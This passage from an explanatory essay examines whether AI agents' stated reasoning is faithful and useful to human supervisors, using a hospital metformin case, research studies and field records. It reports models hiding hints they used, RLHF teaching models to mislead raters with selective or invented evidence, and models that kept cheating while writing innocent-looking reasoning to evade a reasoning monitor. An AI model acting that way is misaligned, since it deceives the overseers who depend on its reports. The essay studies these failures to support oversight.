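The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. Presumably many models mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer as if they had worked it out themselves. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on the definition, so a "faithfulness rate" means little unless the definition is given. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, so DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% in this study isn't evidence that the model improved on the 39% Anthropic reported. Each model saw each version of a question only once, so some of the switches were probably chance. A model that switched by chance had no influence to disclose, so counting these switches would make the rates look lower than they are.

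A supervisor may see only the final answer, which usually left out the hint. A keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning traces and in none of the answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short.

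Real patient records contain many accidental hints. If the admission note says that a consultant would stop metformin, the agent may repeat this opinion and cite the kidney reading as its reason. The pharmacist would then think the agent had reached the same conclusion independently.

### Changing a fact in the patient's record

In a counterfactual test, which needs no planted hint, an engineer changes whatever the agent called decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper about making language models more self-consistent, proposes this approach. Suppose the pharmacy agent recommends stopping metformin "because kidney function has fallen". The engineer copies the man's record into a test system, where the agent can't put any real dose on hold. In one copy, the engineer changes this morning's eGFR from 38 to 58, the same as four months ago. The engineer also changes the creatinine result, from which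 the laboratory calculates eGFR, so that the two results are consistent. In another copy, the engineer changes an irrelevant detail by moving metformin from the top of the drug list to the bottom.

The agent then works through each copy from the beginning, since a different reading might lead it to open different parts of the record. It does so 20 times per copy. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and different explanations for exactly the same input, so one run proves little. These invented results show two ways the test could turn out:

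| Version of the record | "Stop" if the rationale is faithful | "Stop" if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| This morning's eGFR is 58 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Metformin is last in the drug list | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In the middle column, the recommendation depends on the kidney result, as the rationale implies, and not on the order of the drug list. In the right-hand column, the agent mostly recommends stopping whichever drug is listed first, and the kidney result hardly matters.

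A third copy could show whether the agent responds to the fall in kidney function or only to the low level. If the engineer also sets the four-month-old reading to 38, matching the current one, kidney function is low but has not fallen. An agent that still recommends stopping the drug is responding to the level and should give that as its reason. This matters because a stable 38 is a better reason for halving the dose than for stopping the drug.

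The test can also mislead. If the record mentioned an upcoming contrast scan, the agent might still recommend stopping metformin at an eGFR of 58, because either the scan or the original kidney result would be reason enough. The engineer would then wrongly conclude that the kidney result played no part, unless they also tested a copy of the record without the scan.

### Hidden causes in ordinary requests

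Both tests require someone to guess what might have influenced the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the guessing in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their software gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model picks out unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, and runs 5 to 15 experiments that edit the prompt and count how often the behaviour recurs. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

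In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". The function didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum, but Gemma described its output as if it did in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

In another case, the stated reason was false. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

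A model's reasoning can also leave out the deciding factor. A user asked the same model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. It wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of 30 its reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking version appeared only 3 times. A pharmacy agent could similarly follow what it learned in training instead of a hospital's own dosing rule, without mentioning the conflict.

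These examples show that models can give false or incomplete reasons even when no one has planted a hint. Karvonen and colleagues chose them by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

### Workday's test of changing evidence

Workday, which sells AI systems to businesses, tested the explanations themselves in *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four language models a fictional shopper's history and a recommended product, and asked them to explain the recommendation. They then altered the history and asked the models to explain the same recommendation again. The alterations included stray clicks, shuffled dates, purchases that might belong to someone else in the household, a shift in interests and missing data, each at five levels of severity.

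On a scale from 0 to 1, the old and new explanations had an average similarity of 0.51. They were most similar in length, at about 0.7, and scored about 0.6 for similarity in meaning. In one example, the model's first explanation for a skincare product was the shopper's interest in beauty. After the researchers added some sports purchases, the explanation also included the shopper's "active lifestyle", although the product was the same.

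Workday's summary of the experiment, *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, concludes that models substantially rewrite their explanations even after trivial changes to the history. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers never asked for a second explanation with the history unchanged. Language models vary their wording even when the input stays the same, and the score meant to compare meaning measures how many words two texts share. Severe changes lowered the similarity by only 1.7% more than mild ones. Workday takes this to mean that the models react to the mere presence of a change, but we would also expect this result if most of the difference were ordinary rewording.

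Some of the explanations should have changed, too, because the most severe shift in interests replaced up to half of the shopper's history. The models were also fairly small, and Workday acknowledges that it did not test its workplace examples. Its advice to test an explanation separately from the recommendation is still sensible. A hospital that followed it should count changes in the facts a rationale cites, not in its wording, and compare that count with the count from repeated runs on the same record.

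### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The tests described so far change the input. Other tests change the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to find out whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define three properties that faithful reasoning needs. They call the prompt *P*, the written reasoning *C* and the answer *A*.

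- *Sufficiency* means that the reasoning settles the answer. Someone who knows *C* has little uncertainty left about *A*, so the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- *Completeness* means that the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that mattered. Once *C* is known, *P* reveals almost nothing more about *A*, so the mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- *Necessity* means that the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing *C* changes *A*.

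"Kidney function has fallen" isn't sufficient reasoning for stopping metformin, because it supports halving the dose equally well. If a consultant's remark swayed the agent and the reasoning omits it, the reasoning is incomplete. To judge whether the reasoning was necessary to the decision, someone has to alter it and see whether the recommendation changes, because the text alone can't show this. Necessity can't be tested for a rationale that the agent writes after deciding, because that text came too late to affect the decision. The counterfactual test is more useful there, because it examines whether the facts cited in the rationale made a difference.

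Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether altering a model's reasoning changes its answer. They took a model's correct multi-step solutions, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the error carries through to a wrong answer, the answer depended on that step. If the model ignores the error and still gets the right answer, the step was decorative.

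With Google's Gemma-2-9B, errors in the written reasoning carried through to its answers in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The model's accuracy on these tasks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so its written reasoning mattered more where it was less accurate. The type of error doesn't explain this pattern. The mathematics errors were wrong numbers or operations and the others were verbal, but verbal errors in school mathematics carried through only 6.5% of the time, and wrong numbers in hard arithmetic 64.5% of the time.

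However, a model that doesn't repeat an error may still have used its reasoning, because it may have read the faulty step and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried to use a model to separate these cases from those where the reasoning was ignored, but the split depended heavily on the instructions they gave it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at various points and made them answer immediately. They also had another model judge whether the unfinished reasoning already indicated an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the forced answers often matched the final answer from early on, while the written reasoning still read as if the question were open. On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the written reasoning developed more closely together, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

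Boppana and colleagues also measured the models' internal confidence and stopped the reasoning once confidence was high enough. This cut the text by 80% on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. In a comparison of DeepSeek models, the largest settled on its answers earliest. As agents improve, more of their written reasoning about a given problem may therefore contribute nothing to the answer. An agent probably doesn't need written reasoning to recall that an eGFR of 38 is low, but it may need some to weigh a single low reading against a possible scan and a halved dose.

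*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) complicates this picture by comparing edits to the text with changes to the corresponding activity inside the model. For Qwen3-4B, another small model, editing the text suggested that the answer depended on 88.2% of the stated steps, while changing the internal activity gave 76.9%. So editing text can make reasoning look more faithful than it is. In the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share measured internally fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. Longer problems therefore do not always make a model rely more on what it writes, perhaps because a weak model loses track of its reasoning.

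### What training on human approval rewards

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Raters can judge whether an explanation sounds convincing, but they usually can't tell whether it is faithful.

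Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60.5%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, the approval rate rises to 72.5%. To get the same rise through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 81% of the time. Training will favour whichever change is easier to achieve.

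In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models either answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote computer programs. People with relevant experience had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. With a training reward built specifically for the passage questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it. With a reward based on general human preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models barely became more accurate in either setting.

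Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but after training they defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with consistent arguments that contained subtle fallacies. Their programs became harder to read, and more of the faulty ones passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them.

The models were small by current standards, and the reward for programs was crude, since a program only had to pass the two simplest tests. But the general reward for the passage questions came from a public site where users compare chatbots, a common source of training data.

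Later work has found related problems with other kinds of reward. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint but disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues based part of a model's reward on a check of its written reasoning. The model continued to cheat but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent. Rewarding reasoning for looking good can therefore make it useless as a warning of cheating.

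Models trained on carefully researched explanations can still give misleading ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations from their experiments, then tested whether the models' new explanations helped other language models predict the trained models' behaviour. The new explanations helped weak language models but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

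It is less clear how much of the unfaithfulness in ordinary models comes from approval training. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that such training rewards reasons that people find acceptable, whether or not they reflect what happened inside the model, but it does not test this experimentally. If models mainly learned to hide unacceptable reasons, their explanations should mislead most about race or sex. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in predictions of people's incomes in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding unacceptable reasons.

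Training can also make reasoning more faithful. Jia, Benton and Easley changed how models learn from rewards, so that the training signal passed more through the written reasoning and less through shortcuts from prompt to answer. They report that shortcuts then became more visible in the reasoning, in arithmetic with hints and in code repair where a model could cheat on the tests. They used models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on the much larger models behind current agents.

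### Whether unfaithful reasoning can still help

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning counts as an explanation only if someone has verified it by other means. A language model computes many things in parallel, but its text gives one step after another. For example, researchers who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough estimate with remembered sums. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on the reasoning being a true account of the model's workings. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

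Fok and Weld's argument about verification implies that a reason the supervisor can check is useful even if it isn't the model's own. Barez and colleagues accept that such reasons can help doctors, but worry that they encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. People also invent reasons for their decisions, but Barez and colleagues argue that in critical fields, others can check those reasons against documents. A pharmacist can do the same with an agent's reasons if she has its log and the patient's record.

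Mayne and colleagues offer a more direct reply: a model's explanations help predict what it will do. In their experiment, a model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

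(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of their errors (0.06 / 0.20), so the score is 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 family, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

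However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from ordinary models' explanations, and suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues used cases with a short list of standard facts, whereas Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour and mistakes in messy conversations. A metformin decision resembles the cases with standard facts, but an agent's long record of searches and actions is more like the messy conversations. More importantly, a supervisor mostly needs help with odd behaviour and mistakes, and the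 explanations didn't help with those.

The evidence that reasoning matters more on hard tasks is a partial answer to Barez and colleagues. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps are part of how it solves it, and reading them should reveal something. They may still omit an important influence. It seems reasonable to use written reasoning for clues, especially on hard problems, but not as a record of why the agent decided as it did.

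### Which failures a supervisor can detect

An agent can give a false reason for a right recommendation, or a convincing reason for a wrong one. These failures need different remedies.

Suppose the agent recommends stopping metformin because the drug is listed first, but cites the eGFR of 38. A repeat test shows 27, so stopping was right. The pharmacist opens the laboratory result, finds that the reading is real and agrees. She cannot tell from this case that the eGFR was not the agent's real reason, because the cited fact is true and supports the recommendation. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that suggests such failures may be common. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

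The man comes to no harm, but the next patient might. If metformin is also first in that patient's list and their kidneys are healthy, the agent may again recommend stopping it. The pharmacist will probably catch this error, since the agent will have to give a weak or untrue reason. But she may have learned to trust the agent's judgement about kidneys, and people who read incorrect explanations can also pick up the faulty reasoning.

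Suppose the repeat test shows an eGFR of 56 and no scan is planned, so stopping was wrong. The agent had written a fluent account of failing kidneys, and the low reading did produce its recommendation. Its explanation would pass a counterfactual test, because the agent drops the recommendation when the eGFR is changed to 58.

The pharmacist can sometimes detect a convincing reason for a wrong recommendation. If the rationale misquotes the eGFR, she can open the result. If the agent never looked at the imaging schedule, she can look at it herself, provided she can tell from the rationale or the log that the agent didn't (agents' reports often omit such gaps). If every fact is correct but the agent gave too much weight to a single reading, only her own knowledge will help. People also often miss errors they could find. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers had the whole passage in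 front of them and still accepted most of the wrong answers from the model trained with RLHF.

Checking correct recommendations for false reasons is a job for the developer or the hospital, which can rerun a few hundred past cases with the kidney results changed and the drug lists reordered. They would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model, because faithfulness varied widely between models, even those from the same company.

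## What happens in daily use

Experiments usually last an hour or two, and participants know they are being studied. Records from clinics and software companies cover months of ordinary work. They show what people do with an AI's advice when patients are waiting or code is due, but rarely why they do it.

### Traffic lights in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes as they work. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns a colour, a short reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician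 can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. One red alert helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

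| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

The published figures imply that, in the later period, doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. What counts as an error is partly a matter of opinion. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters.

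### How Penda got its staff to act

The tool gave reasons from the start, but at first clinicians often did not act on them. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last alert on some part of the record was still red. For clinicians without the tool, the software generated the same alerts but hid them. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts had made little difference.

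Penda then cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds, because some alerts had been arriving too late. Managers adjusted the alert thresholds, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. They also told each clinician her own left-in-red rate and which tenth of clinicians that rate placed her in. The rate dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

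The weakness of this target is that it rewards agreement with the AI, so a clinician can improve her ranking by accepting a bad alert. The colours were informative, but each was wrong in about a third of visits. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits left in red for treatment, compared with 34% of those left in green.

One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that tested for such benefits in 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this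 difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the result does not rule out a modest benefit.

The trial's most useful evidence on reliance comes from a panel of Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The panel considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6%. The panel knew what the advice was, which may have made departures from it look worse. Even so, under-reliance seems to have been common. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the clinicians had already made a decision when the alert appeared, like the dermatologists who answered first and then mostly kept to their own view.

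Ignoring most advice doesn't protect patients from the bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. In 62% of these encounters, clinicians changed nothing in their notes. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have intended the harmful step anyway. A comparison with encounters where the advice was hidden from clinicians could have shown whether they did. Penda's earlier audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice, while these reviewers found it in 7.8% of encounters. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two reviews probably used different standards.

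### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than AI Consult interrupts a clinician. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take some other action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

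People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

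To find out whether users read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and the comparison doesn't show how many harmless commands the check would block. Despite these limits, the decline over a session is hard to dismiss.

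*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change to OpenAI's Codex. A second agent reviews actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted workspace, and sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

### What an approval rate can't show

Codex's reviewing agent approves about 99% of the actions it examines, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of it. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is approving actions without reading them.

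Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful supervisor rejects nine of the harmful ones and 21 others that she would handle differently. A careless one rejects one harmful request and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate doesn't distinguish them. Only the planted command, which had a known right answer, showed that the testers were missing something.

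Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The same people can evidently be much more critical when the decision is bigger and comes up less often. A rejected plan isn't necessarily bad, though, since users may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

Hospitals have had this problem for decades with drug-safety alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or poor kidney function. The alert typically gives a short reason by naming the drug and the hazard, and it often suggests a change. In a 2014 study of American outpatient care, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients, Nanji's group found that prescribers overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The researchers judged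 60% of those overrides appropriate.

In the outpatient study, the override rate alone did not show whether prescribers were right to override alerts. They overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function, but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Allergy alerts often concern old or doubtful entries in the record, whereas the kidney alerts, the kind that would concern a patient on metformin, were mostly worth following. A hospital that tried to lower both rates would have improved care by reducing kidney overrides, but probably harmed it by reducing allergy overrides.

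### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The time a decision takes can be more revealing. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. A program called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor could sign the refusal as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

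Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes and didn't use AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that because the review took place after treatment, nobody was denied care. A patient could still be left with the bill, however. Cigna's reply is partly persuasive, since a doctor may have nothing to add if the rule is right and the codes don't match. But in that case, the doctor's signature shouldn't be counted as a medical review.

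No rationale could have helped at that speed, because a person can read only about five words in 1.2 seconds. All 300,000 refusals took the doctors about 100 hours.

### What a system would have to record

None of these records isolates the effect of a rationale. Every Penda clinician who saw a red alert could also read the reason for it, so no comparison group saw only the colour. Between the first month and the later period, the software became faster, the thresholds changed and the coaching began. Claude Code's users chose whether to approve actions one by one, so those who did may have had different habits or riskier projects than those who didn't.

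A hospital could find out by showing the rationale with a random half of the pharmacy agent's recommendations and omitting it from the rest. It would need to log at least three things.

- *Wrong recommendations caught.* This requires knowing about those that the pharmacists missed, so experts would have to review a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones.
- *Time spent.* The clock should start when the recommendation appears and stop when the pharmacist decides, with interruptions recorded separately. A rationale that catches no extra errors may still be worth having if it saves half a minute.
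- *Whether she opened the cited evidence.* Opening a laboratory result doesn't prove that she read it. If she accepts without opening it, however, she has probably taken the agent's word for the reading, unless the rationale displayed the result itself.

If pharmacists catch 50% of wrong recommendations without a rationale and 60% with one, the hospital would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, that means about 39,000 recommendations in total, roughly the number of visits in the Penda study. The hospital would need even more if a few pharmacists made most of the decisions. Planting known errors would greatly reduce the number needed, but the software would have to stop those errors before they reached a patient, as it did with the dangerous command.

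### Which decisions should reach a supervisor

A person can't meaningfully approve everything an agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each instruction to Claude Code leads to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic argues that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. Anthropic sells the agent and so benefits from this conclusion, but the number of actions makes the conclusion hard to avoid.

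The supervisor should therefore spend her time on decisions where an error would be serious or hard to undo, and where she can add something. The agent doesn't need the pharmacist's approval to open the laboratory results, and it shouldn't ask her whether to look at the imaging schedule, since it can do so itself before recommending anything. It should bring her the choice between stopping metformin and halving the dose, because that is a judgement call and she may know something about the patient that isn't in the record. It should also bring her the hold on tonight's dose before the hold takes effect.

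Automated checks can take over part of the work, but they catch some errors better than others. Claude Code's check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, which software can often recognise from the command and its context. An order to stop metformin, however, looks ordinary even if the reason for it is a temporary dip in kidney function. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

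Agents can also ask the supervisor to choose. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped to consult the user, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). But an agent won't offer a choice it has missed, for example because it assumed that a low test reading was permanent. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that an application's specification include the points where it must pause for a person. A hospital could require a pause before an agent stops a long-term drug on the basis of a single test.

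Being selective also makes each review more worthwhile. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and rules like this one pick out 100 recommendations that include 15 of the errors. The pharmacist could spend ten minutes on each of those in the time she would need to spend one minute on each of the 1,000. She would also find an error in about one case in seven instead of one in 50, which would help because people have little incentive to check a reliable AI. She would miss the other five errors, so the hospital should still send her a random sample of the remaining 900 to detect whether that number rises to, say, 50.

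## What a short rationale should contain, line by line

Some professionals use fixed formats to hand cases to one another under time pressure. A rationale can borrow from these formats, although they are meant for listeners who can ask questions.

### Formats that professionals already use

Nurses often use a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) when they phone a doctor. In the metformin case, a nurse might say that the man's eGFR is 38 this morning (situation), that it was 58 in August and he takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day (background), that his kidneys seem to be getting worse (assessment), and that she would like the doctor to stop the drug tonight (recommendation). The format makes her separate what she knows from what she thinks and ask for something specific, but she can follow it without disclosing what she is assuming or what she hasn't looked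 at.

Doctors use I-PASS when they hand over patients at the end of a shift. The speaker gives the illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, and situation awareness and contingency plans ("if this happens, do that"). The receiver then repeats the main points back, a step called synthesis.

I-PASS has better evidence than SBAR. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals, before and after they introduced I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Oral handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4). The study had no control group, but unpreventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from treating healthier patients.

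Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). The share of written handovers that usually or always had all five parts rose from 10% to 74%. Junior doctors reported 47% fewer cases in which a bad handover had harmed a patient. This is weaker evidence than the 2014 count, because the doctors reporting the harm were taking part in the programme. Several of the researchers also hold shares in a company that teaches I-PASS, though they designed the study before the company existed.

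In both studies, the hospitals also trained their doctors, had senior colleagues observe handovers and ran a campaign to keep the programme going. The studies therefore don't show that the five headings alone, or any one of them, caused the improvement.

American intelligence analysts have to disclose much more. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, requires them to put the main message first, describe the quality and age of their sources, separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and acknowledge contrary information. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their judgement.

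Analysts must also state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while confidence describes how good the basis for that estimate is. An analyst might write that the man's kidney damage is likely to be lasting, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because there is only one low reading.

Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, found that 108 intelligence professionals strongly endorsed these standards. Endorsement by the people who write the analyses doesn't show that the standards help readers make better decisions.

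| Line of a rationale | SBAR | I-PASS | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and urgency | Recommendation | Illness severity, action list | Main message first |
| Deciding fact and its source | Fact only | Fact only | Fact, source and age |
| Rule applied | No | No | The reasoning behind a judgement |
| Main assumption | No | No | Yes |
| What was not checked | No | No | Gaps in the information |
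| Strongest reason against | No | No | Contrary information |
| What would change the recommendation | No | If/then plans | Signs that would alter the judgement |
| Record on similar cases | No | No | No |

None of the formats includes a record on similar cases, probably because colleagues rarely keep count of each other's mistakes. Software can.

### A rationale for the metformin case

Suppose today is 3 December. This rationale has 96 words, and the italics mark links.

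> I recommend stopping metformin. The decision is needed before the 18:00 dose, which is already on hold. The deciding fact is the patient's eGFR, which was 38 at 06:40 on 3 December, down from 58 on 4 August. Under the drug label, metformin should be stopped below 30, and its benefit should be weighed against its risk below 45. I am assuming the fall is lasting, but only one low reading supports this. I have not checked the imaging or surgery schedules. The case against stopping is that metformin is controlling his blood sugar, and halving the dose is accepted practice at an eGFR of 38. I would change this recommendation if a repeat eGFR were 45 or above and no contrast scan were planned. Reviewers agreed with my recommendations in 31 of 40 cases with one low reading.

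The rule matches A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets* (2026), a US label that took effect on 4 February. The record is invented.

### What supports each line

**Action and urgency.** This line states what the agent recommends and how urgent the decision is. ODNI's analysts lead with the main message, and I-PASS patient handoffs open with how ill the patient is. Nobody seems to have tested this line separately, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A pharmacist with a queue has to know what she is deciding and whether it can wait.

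**Deciding fact.** This line has some of the best support, because participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment found the underlying documents more useful than anything the AI wrote about them. They also tried to guess how reliable each document was, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources. A rationale should therefore show where a fact comes from and how old it is. A separate directive for American intelligence agencies, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires that readers be able to find and retrieve the sources.

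The value and date belong in the text because many readers won't open a link. In the experiment where most people never opened a source, over-reliance was still lower when the AI listed sources. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' credibility had more effect than their contents. The researchers had chosen accurate sources there, but an agent's link could make a bad recommendation look well supported. One link is also better than five, because some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants didn't look at all the screenshots when several supported a single point.

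The word "deciding" is a claim about the agent, which only the hospital's counterfactual tests can check.

**Rule.** The case for including this line also rests on reasoning. When the rule appears next to the number, the pharmacist can see that the label permits stopping at 38 but doesn't require it, so the agent's recommendation goes beyond what the rule requires.

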